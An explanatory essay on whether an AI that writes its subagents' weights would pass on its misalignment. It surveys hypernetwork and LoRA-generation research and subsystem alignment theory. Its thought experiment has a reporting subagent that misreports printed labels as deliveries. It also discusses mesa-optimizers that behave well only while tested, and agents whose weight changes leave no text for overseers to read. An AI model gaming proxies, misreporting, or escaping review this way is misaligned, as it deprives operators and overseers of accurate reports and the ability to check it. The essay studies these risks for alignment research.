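# When an AI writes the weights of its own subagents: would it pass on its misalignment?

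## What does it mean for an AI to write a subagent's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, and its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Changing the weights of a network that plays one video game can make it play another, or do nothing useful. An AI system that can output a good set of weights can build a new network directly and give it part of its own work. The system is then called the generator, and the new network is its subagent. A subagent works under its generator, unlike a successor, which replaces it. The safety question is whether a generator with flawed objectives would pass the flaw on to all of its subagents, some of them, or none.

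### Weights, training and misalignment

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examined a network of 20,486 weights that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. The network receives a 10 × 10 grid that marks where the paddle, ball and bricks are. It multiplies these inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the totals through two layers of 32 units each, and outputs a move. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do the same sort of arithmetic with billions of weights.

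Normally, training finds these numbers, rather than anyone choosing them. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes many training techniques as local search, which starts from a random candidate, tries small tweaks until one performs better, and repeats until the result is good. Gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, calculates which way to nudge each weight to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the network's actions in some environment.

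Training favours whatever raises the score, and the score only stands in for what the developers want. A system can therefore end up misaligned, meaning that its behaviour pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) mentions a small example. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that is meant to hop forward, and its standard reward includes a bonus of one point for every time step it survives. Methods that search over whole sets of weights can get stuck on robots that stay alive without moving, so the researchers, following earlier work, removed the bonus. A motionless robot is easy to spot, but a more capable system may behave well throughout training and depart from the developers' intention only in situations that training never covered.

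### Four ways for an AI to get a helper

The simplest way for an AI to make a subagent is to prompt a copy of itself. The copy has the same weights, so it also has any flaws in them. It differs only in its written instructions, which a person can at least read.

An AI can also write a subagent as ordinary code, which a person can read. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* describes a "meta agent" that designs other agents as Python programs. The paper claims that these short programs are easier to interpret than the agents of earlier systems, which adjusted the connections between a fixed set of components. A review on a personal blog accepts this claim with a reservation. However, such a program may call a language model for the hard parts, and the code does not show what the model will do.

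Training a new network gives the AI less direct control over the weights. It picks the data, the network's layout and the scoring rule, and then a standard algorithm finds the weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer (the type of network behind language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters (roughly, weights), and Codex produced one with 1,644. Neither agent had to choose any individual weight. The algorithm may therefore find a network that does well for reasons nobody planned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for the case in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. Such a model, called a mesa-optimizer,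 searches for ways to meet an objective, which may differ from the one it was scored on in training.

When an AI outputs a subagent's weights directly, it skips the training search for that particular network. Papailiopoulos keeps separate rankings of networks that add numbers, depending on whether they were trained or somebody set their weights analytically. The smallest trained network has 62 parameters, and the smallest hand-coded one has 10. He explains that a hand-coded solution only has to exist, and gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find it. Several of the hand-coded entries are listed as built partly with AI coding tools, though people directed that work.

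General-purpose language models can now do this without such help, at least for small networks. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of the Breakout network in a single reply, without being able to run code or test a draft. The network scored 517. When Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, they got 514, 550 and 307. They then asked two AI models to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python from its weights and the game's specifications, without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, so this network was a program written as weights. Astra's networks averaged only 50% accuracy on handwritten digits, which no short program can recognize well. A crude method that compares each image with the average image of each digit got 82%, and a trained network of the same layout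 got about 97%.

Based on these results, writing weights is currently closer to coding than to training, but every model that Goworek and colleagues tested still scored higher with a Python program than with a network. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored about 31.

The generator can also be a hypernetwork, a neural network trained specifically to output the weights of another network. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) traces hypernetworks back to 1992 and distinguishes them from recent work in which a language model writes the weights of a separate model that receives no gradient training. Many current hypernetworks write only part of a network. As *vSFT* (2026) recounts, they turn a text, such as a task description or a document, into a LoRA adapter, which is a compact set of weights added to an already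 trained base model to change its behaviour while the base model's own weights stay fixed. The behaviour of such a subagent depends partly on the generator and partly on how the base model was trained, so it is harder to show that a flaw came from the generator.

Writing weights directly can be combined with training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) uses a language model to find a workable structure, which gradient descent can then refine. Four of its controllers were tested on a real tractor with the weights exactly as the language models had written them. Two were repairs of existing networks and two were designed from scratch. All four steered the tractor along the whole test path without intervention. The best came within about 1 cm of a standard steering method and the weakest within about 9 cm.

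Weight-writing differs from the alternatives in two ways that matter for safety. First, the generator can in principle set every weight in the subagent, so only its own skill limits how closely the subagent fits its objectives. Second, weights are generally much harder for a person to read than a prompt or a program. Networks that a language model compiles from a simple rule are an exception for now, but nobody has shown that networks would stay readable if generators learned to write them for tasks that have no simple rule.

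### Kwiatkowski's question

Ariel Kwiatkowski, who posts on the forum LessWrong as kwiat.dev, asked whether anyone had tried to work with neural networks that predict the weights of other neural networks in the context of "something like subsystem alignment". Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent. Kwiatkowski gave the example of a reinforcement learning agent that first learns about its environment, then creates a subagent by outputting either the subagent's weights or an embedding of its policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and an embedding is a shorter list of numbers that represents it. The subagent then acts in the environment to obtain the reward.

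Kwiatkowski gives no argument for the design, but its appeal is presumably that an agent that already understands its environment might write exactly the helper it needs, whereas a search would return one that merely scored well. Kwiatkowski does not specify who sets the reward, whether the first agent's reward depends on the subagent's, or whether the subagent keeps learning after it is created. Each of these would affect what the two networks end up pursuing.

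The closest match among published experiments is the work of Faccio and colleagues. Their generator takes as input a command specifying the total reward a new policy should earn, and outputs the policy's weights. The policy then acts in a simulated environment, and the generator learns only from the record of which weights earned how much reward. Unlike Kwiatkowski's agent, it never explores the environment itself. After training, a single generator could produce policies for any level of reward seen during training, including low ones. *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) comes nearer to the "first learn, then write" order because its hypernetwork takes facts about the environment's rewards and dynamics and outputs a policy to suit them, but the researchers supply those facts.

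No published experiment has had a capable AI with flawed objectives write the weights of its own subagents and then measured what those subagents pursued. Indirect evidence comes from theoretical arguments about agents and their parts, from weight generators like the ones above, and from studies in which one model acquires a trait of another by training on its outputs. The generators show what an AI can write, but not what a misaligned AI would write. The studies of trait transfer do measure the spread of something like a flaw, but it spreads through training rather than through a generator that sets the weights.

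### Three objectives and a warehouse

To ask whether a flaw has travelled, one needs to keep apart three objectives, each of which can be thought of as a ranking of outcomes from better to worse:

- $U$ is the intended objective, what the human developers want the system to pursue.
- $G$ is the generator's operative objective, what its behaviour in fact pursues, whether or not anyone intended it.
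- $S_i$ is the operative objective of subagent number $i$.

The generator is misaligned when $G$ differs from $U$ in a way that matters. A subagent shows inheritance when $S_i$ shares that flaw because the generator made the subagent. It shows drift when its flaw matches neither $G$ nor $U$. Some subagents have no lasting goal, so they hardly have an $S_i$ to compare.

Imagine an AI that runs a warehouse. The company wants complete orders to reach customers on time and at a sensible cost, and it wants accurate records of this. Together, these goals are $U$. During training, though, the company scored the AI by the number of orders marked as shipped, and the system marks an order as shipped when its label prints. The AI came to pursue printed labels, which is $G$. On most days the difference is invisible, because the truck leaves soon after the labels print. When the truck breaks down, the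 AI prints the labels anyway. Now suppose the AI writes the weights of three subagents, one for routing, one for purchasing and one for reporting.

The reporting helper sends the managers a daily summary and counts printed labels as deliveries. This is inheritance because $S_3$ has the same flaw as $G$ and the generator put it there. If the company had separately trained a reporting network on the same misleading records, that network would make the same mistake without inheriting it, and the remedy would be better records. When the flaw is inherited, the company has reason to suspect everything else the generator wrote.

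The purchasing helper ends up with a goal that matches neither $U$ nor $G$. The AI needed full shelves because it cannot print labels for goods that are out of stock. In the cases it considered when it wrote the weights, bulk discounts and full shelves went together, and the network it wrote actually pursues low prices per item. One spring, the helper fills the aisles with cheap garden furniture that nobody ordered. Customers have to wait, which is bad under $U$, and the AI prints fewer labels, which is bad under $G$. This is drift, and even a misaligned generator would have a reason to correct it.

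The routing helper takes a floor plan and a list of shelves, returns a path for the picking cart, and stops. It keeps nothing from one request to the next. Rohin Shah described this possibility in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). He objected that subagents need not have long-term goals, since they could pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only familiar strategies. He gave his own writing as an example. While he works on a post, he aims only to write a good one, without thinking about his wider goals, yet he doesn't polish every word endlessly. He was unsure why this works for him. A helper without a lasting goal can still do damage. If the AI leaves the fire exits off the floor plan, the routing helper will send carts to block them. The helper would then serve $G$ without having $G$ as its own goal, so a company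 that found no trace of $G$ in its subagents could not conclude that they were safe to use.

A helper's job does not determine its outcome. The reporting helper might have drifted, or it might have followed $U$ and reported honestly, perhaps because the managers check its summaries against customer complaints and the AI needed to keep them from finding a discrepancy. Telling these cases apart requires situations in which the objectives lead to different behavior. For example, on a day when every truck leaves on time, a reporting helper that counts labels and one that counts deliveries produce the same summary.

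Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the goals of the whole. A part usually has a narrower goal than the whole, and if it pursues that goal hard enough, it can damage everything else. The parts are therefore judged against the agent's own objective, $G$. By that standard, the purchasing helper is a failure and the reporting helper is a success, although the company would want to switch off both.

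## How do today's weight generators work?

The AI in the warehouse example could write any network it needed. Existing weight generators are much more limited. Most are hypernetworks, which do nothing except write weights, and most of these write only LoRA adapters.

### Training a network to write weights

A hypernetwork takes an input $z$ that describes a task, such as a sentence, a document or a few worked examples, and outputs a list of numbers. These numbers become the weights of a second network, which attempts the task, and a loss function measures how wrong its answers are. Gradient descent traces the error back through the second network to the hypernetwork and adjusts only the hypernetwork, whereas ordinary training would adjust the second network's own weights. The hypernetwork should write better weights next time.

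In symbols, training looks for the hypernetwork weights $\phi$ that achieve

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,D)}\left[\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f(x;\,H_\phi(z)),\,y\big)\right]$$

$H_\phi(z)$ is the list of weights that the hypernetwork writes for the task $z$. $D$ is a set of $|D|$ examples of that task, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The written network's answer to $x$ is $f(x;\,H_\phi(z))$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as that answer gets further from $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the training tasks.

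For example, suppose the task is to multiply by $z$, the written network has one weight $w$ and computes $wx$, and the hypernetwork also has one weight and writes $w = \phi z$. The ideal value of $\phi$ is 1, but training starts at 0.5. For "multiply by 2", the hypernetwork writes $w = 1$, so the network outputs 3 for the input 3, when it should output 6. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (3-6) \times 3 = -18$. Raising $\phi$ raises $w$ by twice as much, so the slope with respect to $\phi$ is $-36$. A step of 0.01 times the size of that slope raises $\phi$ to 0.86, and the hypernetwork now writes $w = 1.72$. It also writes 4.3, up from 2.5, for "multiply by 5", a task it was not trained on.

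This sharing makes hypernetworks useful because it lets them write networks for tasks they weren't trained on. It also means one bad adjustment to $\phi$ can affect every network the generator writes.

### Why most generators write adapters

A single weight matrix in a large language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries, and the model contains many such matrices. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that a hypernetwork that rewrote them in full would have to output billions of values every time. A LoRA adapter avoids this by expressing the change to a matrix as the product of two thin ones:

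$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

$W$ is the base model's matrix, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the change. In an adapter of rank 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer than the full matrix. In general, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ entries instead of $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of values entering the matrix and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number leaving it.

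This saving limits what the adapter can do. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers that reach the matrix to 8, and $B$ turns those 8 into a change in the output. The adapter can therefore respond to only eight features of its input at that point, and it can change the output in only eight directions. This is often enough to change a model's behaviour a lot, as some of the results below show. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly.

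Generating an adapter also takes so little compute that a system can do it constantly. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* can produce a different adapter for every question, and *MoEGen* (2026) also tailors its adapters to individual inputs. A company using such a system would have no fixed subagent to inspect before deployment.

### Learning from tasks or from checkpoints

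*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) divides weight generators into hypernetworks and generative models. The generative models include diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new examples that resemble their training data. A diffusion model that generates weights is trained on checkpoints, which are saved copies of networks' weights, just as one that generates images is trained on pictures.

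The objective above scores a hypernetwork on the behaviour of the network it writes. A model trained on checkpoints is instead scored on how closely its output resembles previously trained networks, so it can be trained without running any network it writes. It may also reproduce memorised checkpoints.

The similarity of two networks' weights is only a rough guide to how similarly they behave. Han and colleagues explain that swapping two units within a layer doesn't change what a network computes, as long as their connections to the next layer move with them. A layer of 32 units, like those in the Breakout network, can be ordered in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways. Two checkpoints can therefore have quite different weights and do exactly the same thing, while a small error in an important weight can change what a network does. Training on tasks avoids this problem, but it only checks the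 behaviour that the tasks test.

### Text-to-LoRA and Doc-to-LoRA

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built a hypernetwork that turns a written description of a task into an adapter for a language model. They trained it in two ways. In one, the hypernetwork learned to reproduce the weights of existing adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, it wrote adapters for many language tasks and was scored on how well the adapted model did them.

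After training on nine existing adapters, including one for school maths problems, the hypernetwork could regenerate versions that matched the originals on the corresponding tests. This mainly tests storage, since the hypernetwork had already seen all nine. According to Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* page, it lost some information when it stored hundreds of adapters.

New tasks are a better test of whether a generator could write useful subagents. On these, the version trained on tasks outperformed a single adapter trained on many tasks at once, and Charakorn and colleagues found that it improved as they added training tasks. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports that clear descriptions gave results comparable to those of specialised adapters, but that performance fell when the description was vague or the task was unlike the training data. So the person describing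 the task still has to know what the subagent should do.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), by much the same team, writes an adapter from a document instead. It builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer questions without a document as it would with the document in its prompt. Doing this separately for every document is slow, so the hypernetwork learns to predict in one step an adapter with roughly the same effect, using the base model's internal states as it processes the document.

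The researchers hid a fact in a long text and asked the adapted model to recall it without seeing the text again. Accuracy was nearly perfect even when the text was more than four times the length the base model could normally take in. On ordinary question-answering tests, *Doc-to-LoRA* beat standard context distillation when computing power was limited, and used much less memory and time. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* reports that both systems write an adapter in under a second once the hypernetwork has been trained.

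However, a model that can recall a document may not be able to act on it. *vSFT* tested the pretrained Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork on simulated household chores, and the adapted model almost never succeeded until the hypernetwork was trained further on that kind of task.

The base model also seems to supply much of the ability. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks with between 167 million and 2.8 billion parameters to add facts to fixed language models. A larger language model helped much more than a larger hypernetwork. The hypernetworks gained slightly less from larger language models than ordinary fine-tuning did on questions like those in training, but more on questions about unfamiliar subjects.

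### Adapters for agents

More recent systems write adapters for agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. An agent normally keeps the relevant "skill", a document that explains how to handle a kind of task, in its prompt. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to turn this document into a rank-8 adapter, so the agent no longer needs the text. They first trained the hypernetwork on about 100,000 such documents to write adapters that let the model reproduce them. They then trained it on examples of agents using skills.

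The table compares the generated adapters with three alternatives. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a countertop. SkillEval tests skills on coding-agent tasks. ALFWorld figures are percentages of 274 attempts, and SkillEval figures are average scores over four runs of 100 tasks.

| Test and base model | No skill | Skill in prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Generated adapter |
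|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.57 | 75.91 | 91.24 | 93.43 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.64 | 24.45 | 82.12 | 90.15 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.30 | 63.50 | 94.53 | 95.26 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.57 | 42.48 | 53.00 | 48.89 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.56 | 57.79 | 61.42 | 57.83 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.23 | 60.96 | 61.98 | 63.12 |

On household chores, the generated adapters did at least as well as fine-tuning, though with the largest model they led by only two chores out of 274. They had an advantage because the agent switched between five adapters depending on the type of chore, while the fine-tuned agent used one for everything. On the more realistic coding tasks, where the fine-tuned agents could still read the skill documents, fine-tuning did better with two of the three base models. With the smallest model, a generated adapter was no better than having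 no skill.

An adapter can also lose part of the document it came from. Zhao and colleagues built on an earlier hypernetwork, *SHINE* (2026), and first checked what its adapters retained. They compared a set of documents of mixed lengths with a set of longer ones. In the longer set, the error in reproducing code was about 13% higher, while the error for instructions about how to behave was about 57% higher. They then gave instructions extra weight in training, which helped only a little. An AI judge's average score for the reconstructed documents rose from 38.38 to 39.73 out of 100, both "weakly correct" under the scoring guide.

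That matters for a subagent because a skill often includes limits as well as methods. One training document, a checklist for releasing software, allows only critical fixes to be released on Fridays. The subagent could learn from its adapter how to release software but lose the Friday rule. If the generator's objective also favoured that rule, losing it would be drift and not a result of the generator being misaligned.

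Zhao and colleagues also tried a loop in which the system revises its own skills. A language model drafts a skill, the hypernetwork turns it into an adapter, and the agent attempts the task. A verifier then accepts the result or returns feedback on what went wrong. After a rejection, the system rewrites the skill's text and generates a new adapter. On tasks that need one skill, this raised the average score from 46.89 to 53.18, and to 56.47 when the agent also carried over a blend of adapters from earlier successes. The experiments were small, and the researchers say they have not yet tested the loop with unreliable feedback.

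*vSFT* uses a similar loop to correct an agent after each failed attempt. A supervisor, either another language model or the agent itself, reads the record of the attempt and writes what went wrong and what to do next time. A hypernetwork with 421 million trainable parameters turns this feedback, together with the agent's standing instructions, into a rank-8 adapter. The agent then tries again with the new adapter, which replaces the previous one, for up to ten attempts in total.

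To train the hypernetwork, the researchers collected successful attempts by agents that had the feedback in their prompts. They then removed the feedback from the prompts, gave it only to the hypernetwork, and trained the hypernetwork until the agent it adapted took the same actions as before.

With a small language model as both agent and supervisor, *vSFT* succeeded on 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.8% for Reflexion, a method that puts similar feedback in the prompt. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached 84.0%, and 85.8% with nine retries. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 56.1% without retries and 83.1% when combined with Reflexion. *vSFT* reached only 64.7% on its first attempt, so most of its advantage comes from how well the agent responds to correction. On WebShop, a simulated online store, *vSFT* succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 50% for GiGPO, another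 reinforcement learning method.

The supervisor doesn't have to be much more capable than the agent. On WebShop, the success rate was 49% with the small model as supervisor, 54% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 56% with GLM-5.1. The supervisor writes ordinary text, which a person could read before the hypernetwork converts it.

Reading the text would not reveal everything the adapter does, though. The researchers generated an adapter from instructions for household chores, then tested the adapted model on unrelated tasks with long documents. Its score for looking up a stored value fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while its score on English multiple-choice questions rose from 17.8 to 64.3. Nobody had asked for these changes in ability, but they don't show that the agent had acquired a new objective. Still, the hypernetwork's training rewarded success at chores and put no constraint on what the adapter did elsewhere,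 so it would not have caught an unwanted objective that appeared only in other settings either.

### Writing a complete network

With adapters, most of a subagent still comes from its base model. Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, avoided this by having a hypernetwork write a small, self-contained network. Their puzzles consist of a row of coloured cells and a hidden rule, such as reversing the row or filling in a gap. The hypernetwork sees three worked examples of the rule and writes a network to apply it to new rows. The hypernetwork has 10,156 weights of its own and writes 1,204 for the new network, which is everything except the part that encodes the colours, which the two networks share.

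When the researchers gave the hypernetwork each puzzle's rule type, out of 14 possible types, the networks it wrote solved 93% of the test puzzles, compared with 57.4% without this hint. A network written for one puzzle also worked about as well on others with the same rule, without further input from the hypernetwork, so it could serve as an independent helper for that one job.

The hypernetwork did much worse on types of rule missing from its training. Working from examples alone, the networks it wrote got 9.1% of these puzzles exactly right. Three-quarters of those correct answers came from one type, pattern copying, which closely resembled a type in the training set. On puzzles that combined two familiar rules, the networks got 1% right.

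The design of the hypernetwork may contribute to this. Its last layer takes eight numbers, multiplies each by a fixed pattern of 1,204 weights, and adds up the results, so every network it can write is a mixture of the same eight patterns. The hypernetwork sets nearly all of the helper's weights but can't set them independently, which gives it far less control than the number of weights suggests. Fehr and Torr chose this bottleneck deliberately and expect that larger networks may need similar restrictions.

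### How far these systems are from an AI that builds its own helpers

The main systems compare as follows.

| System | Who chooses the task | Fixed base model? | What the generator writes | Is the generator an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Text-to-LoRA* | A user, by describing it | Yes | A LoRA adapter | No |
| *Doc-to-LoRA* | A user, by supplying a document and asking questions | Yes | A LoRA adapter | No |
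| Zhao and colleagues | A user or a benchmark, though a language model may write the skill | Yes | A rank-8 adapter for a model with 4 to 9 billion weights | No |
| *vSFT* | A benchmark, while a supervisor writes the feedback | Yes | A rank-8 adapter for one matrix in each layer of a model with 4 billion weights | No, but the agent can be its own supervisor |
| Fehr and Torr | The researchers, by giving three examples | No | 1,204 weights, nearly the whole network | No |

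None of these generators decides that it needs a helper, and none gains anything when the helper succeeds. A hypernetwork only maps descriptions to weights, much like the routing helper in the warehouse. It probably has no operative objective $G$ beyond that, so there may be no goal for its subagents to inherit, though they can still inherit its mistakes. The researchers scored the subagents only on how well they did their assigned tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what the subagents would pursue when those tasks conflict with something else.

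The general-purpose language models that wrote Breakout networks are a partial exception because they can also work as agents, but people told them what to write, and the networks were tiny. Of the current systems, those that write useful changes to large models have the least capacity to plan.

The agent loops begin to connect these abilities. When the *vSFT* agent supervises itself, it describes in words how its next version should differ, and the hypernetwork computes the weight changes to produce that difference. A flawed agent could already write bad advice, but people could read it. The researchers suggest that future work remove this separation by building agents that generate their own weight changes directly. *SHINE* already uses the language model's own weights as part of its hypernetwork. If an agent could go straight from its plans to a helper's weights, it might no longer produce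 any text for its overseers to check.

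## Does writing subagents directly avoid the subsystem alignment problem?

An agent that writes a helper's weights directly doesn't have to accept whatever network training finds. This might make it easier to stop the helper from working against the agent, which is the problem Kwiatkowski had in mind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out that problem in a survey of why it is hard to describe agents that are part of the world they act on, and suggests that it may be easier to solve for parts that an AI creates on purpose. The case here rests on theory and on what is known about how hypernetworks work.

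### Why an agent's parts might work against it

An agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem has to split it into smaller ones. Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why the resulting parts may conflict: subgoals, pointers and search.

In their example of a subgoal, an agent that designs houses creates a part to design the stairs. If the part cares only about stairs, it might fill the bedrooms with stairs. It should care about stairs only in the context of houses, so its goal needs a pointer, meaning a reference back to the larger goal.

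Pointers are hard to use because the part is supposed to have a smaller problem than the whole. If it has to understand everything that makes a house good, the agent has put a second house-designing agent inside itself and saved no work. If it aims at something simpler, such as a score from the rest of the system, it can succeed by convincing the rest of the system that the stairs are good, even if they aren't. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once something optimizes for it.

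An agent that doesn't know how to make a part at all can search for one by trying many candidates and keeping the one that scores best. But that candidate may be a mesa-optimizer, an optimizer with its own objective. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a search that looks for something that makes pizza and finds an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough. The two objectives agree until there is a way to knead more dough without making any pizza. A search can therefore fail because the score doesn't capture what the agent wants, or because the system it finds doesn't pursue the score. A sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer might also work out that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.

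These problems get worse if one part becomes more capable than the rest of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts, using those beliefs to check how well its actions are going. If the acting part becomes much more capable, fooling the part that forms beliefs may become easier than doing well. The design is not robust to relative scale, because it works only while the parts are about equally powerful. They advise against relying on an agent to outsmart its own parts without a strong reason to think it always can. A generator starts with a large advantage over a subagent whose every weight it chose, but it could lose that advantage if the subagent keeps learning.

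Demski and Garrabrant admit that an agent with two such distinct parts isn't very realistic. In the comments on the forum version of their argument, Garrabrant added that he thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction (drift, in the case of a written subagent) than to have a deliberately built part take over and pursue exactly the goal its programmers gave it.

### The exception for parts made on purpose

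Demski and Garrabrant concede that subsystem alignment might not be so hard for parts that humans design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI "explicitly spins up". A generator that decides it needs a route planner and writes one seems to fit the second case.

However, the concession applies only if the designer knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate its goals robustly. An AI could create a subagent deliberately and still not know how to do either, just as a manager can deliberately hire someone and give them the wrong instructions. Even if a generator could get its own objective into a network for some jobs, which is a separate question, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent could design all its parts this way. At some point it will have split the problem up as far as it knows how, and it will have to resort to trial and error.

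The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote suggest where that point comes today. Astra wrote a network that could play Breakout, which a short program can also play, but its network for recognizing handwritten digits did far worse than one trained in the ordinary way. If the warehouse AI needed a helper to read handwritten labels, it would do better to train one, which would mean searching again. So the exception covers jobs that the generator understands well enough to write out in full, which are probably also the jobs where it least needs an intelligent helper.

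### Is writing weights design or search?

From the outside, a hypernetwork seems to design a subagent, because it produces one in a single pass without trying out alternatives. In *DCoPilot* (2026), a hypernetwork for data centres takes a specification and writes the weights of a control policy to suit it, and the policy goes straight into use.

The hypernetwork had to learn to do this, though. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) describes hypernetworks as "fully-amortized optimization", meaning that the work of optimizing is spread over many uses. The search for good weights happens during the hypernetwork's training, and the hypernetwork can then predict good weights for a new task from the task's data, without checking how well they score. Han and colleagues similarly say that learning a process for generating weights replaces searching for one set of weights among all possible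 sets.

In some systems, the search has clearly moved into the hypernetwork's training. According to *HyperNet Fields* (2024), the standard method first optimizes a separate set of weights for each training example, usually by gradient descent, and then trains the hypernetwork to reproduce those weights. *HyperNet Fields* avoids running each search to the end by training its hypernetwork to predict the path that gradient descent would take.

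*DISC* (2026) is harder to classify. Its hypernetwork writes a policy over several rounds, each with "forward", "backward" and "update" steps modelled on those of gradient descent. But all three are learned components, and none calculates a gradient from a loss. *DISC* says that this is not optimization in the traditional sense. That seems right, since the system has learned what revisions tend to look like but gets no feedback on whether a draft works.

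*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, argues that it matters that the search happened earlier. A direct optimizer works out the best answer to each new problem, as a chess program does when it explores possible moves. With enough computing power, it can find an answer quite unlike anything it has produced before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from solutions it has already learned, so its behaviour should stay closer to what its training covered, and the main risk is that it generalizes badly. This fits Fehr and Torr's finding that their hypernetwork mostly failed on unfamiliar types of rule. Such a failure would usually be drift, and often plain incompetence.

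Moving the search earlier also removes the step in which candidate subagents compete to be chosen. A mesa-optimizer can behave well in order to survive selection only if there is a selection process, and a network that a hypernetwork writes in one pass doesn't go through one. Selection acts on the hypernetwork instead, because training keeps whatever ways of writing weights led to good scores.

Those habits can still be bad. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to go to doors or to red things, and its score will be the same either way. If a hypernetwork is trained to write policies for such mazes, nothing in its training favours policies that seek doors over policies that seek red things. If it learns to write the second kind, it will keep writing them for new mazes, and it can't catch the error as it writes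 because it has no separate representation of a door to check them against.

Search can also return after the weights are written. *Hyper-Universal Policy Approximation* (2022) trained a hypernetwork on 50 maps to write policies for finding a goal, then tested it on new maps. Some policies could not reach the goal from every position, and the paper suggests repairing them with a little reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues' loop rejects failed attempts and generates a new adapter, which is also trial and error, though with informed guesses.

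*Selection vs Control*, a forum post that responds to Hubinger and colleagues, helps to explain why the line is so hard to draw. If testing an option takes very little computation, a system can try them all and keep the best. As tests take more computation, the system has to choose more carefully what to try, until it gets only one attempt. A generator that writes one network and uses it is at that end of the range. If it writes 1,000 networks and keeps the best scorer, it has halved the field about ten times, which Hubinger and colleagues would count as ten bits of optimization. The network it keeps might merely look good on the test.

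On balance, a hypernetwork's output is the product of an earlier search, so the concession in *Embedded Agency* doesn't cover it. Astra's Breakout networks are closer to design because they implement a rule that can be stated separately and compared with the weights. The concession applies only if the designer understands why the weights will do what it wants, but that understanding can come from training. Astra acquired its skill that way, as any engineer does, in a sense.

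### When could a written network be an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching for a good shape. By this definition, a written network that only applies fixed rules isn't an optimizer either.

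"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that "mesa-optimizer" doesn't mean "subagent". The paper is mostly about simple training algorithms that happen to find an optimizer, although it notes that some of its reasoning also applies when an intelligent agent chooses to create a subagent. A generator might deliberately write a planning algorithm and put an objective into it. That would produce an optimizer without a search stumbling on one, and the generator would at least know what objective it had put in. By contrast, a hypernetwork that had learned to write planners because planners scored well would be producing mesa-optimizers.

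Whether training favours an internal search depends partly on how varied the job is. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model, in which training ends up with the value of $x$ that gives

$$x^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

$P$ is the total optimization, in bits, that training can supply, and $N$ is the number of situations that each need a different policy. $x$ is how much optimization the network does in each situation, and $f(x)$ is how much of $P$ training must use to build a network that can do that much. Training has to divide the rest of $P$ among all $N$ situations, while the network can apply all of $x$ to its current situation.

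Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits. Building a search uses 400 of them, and the search then contributes 20 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, training without a search gives each situation 100 bits, while building the search gives each only $60 + 20 = 80$. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without the search and $6 + 20 = 26$ with it. The search is worth building when there are more than 20 situations.

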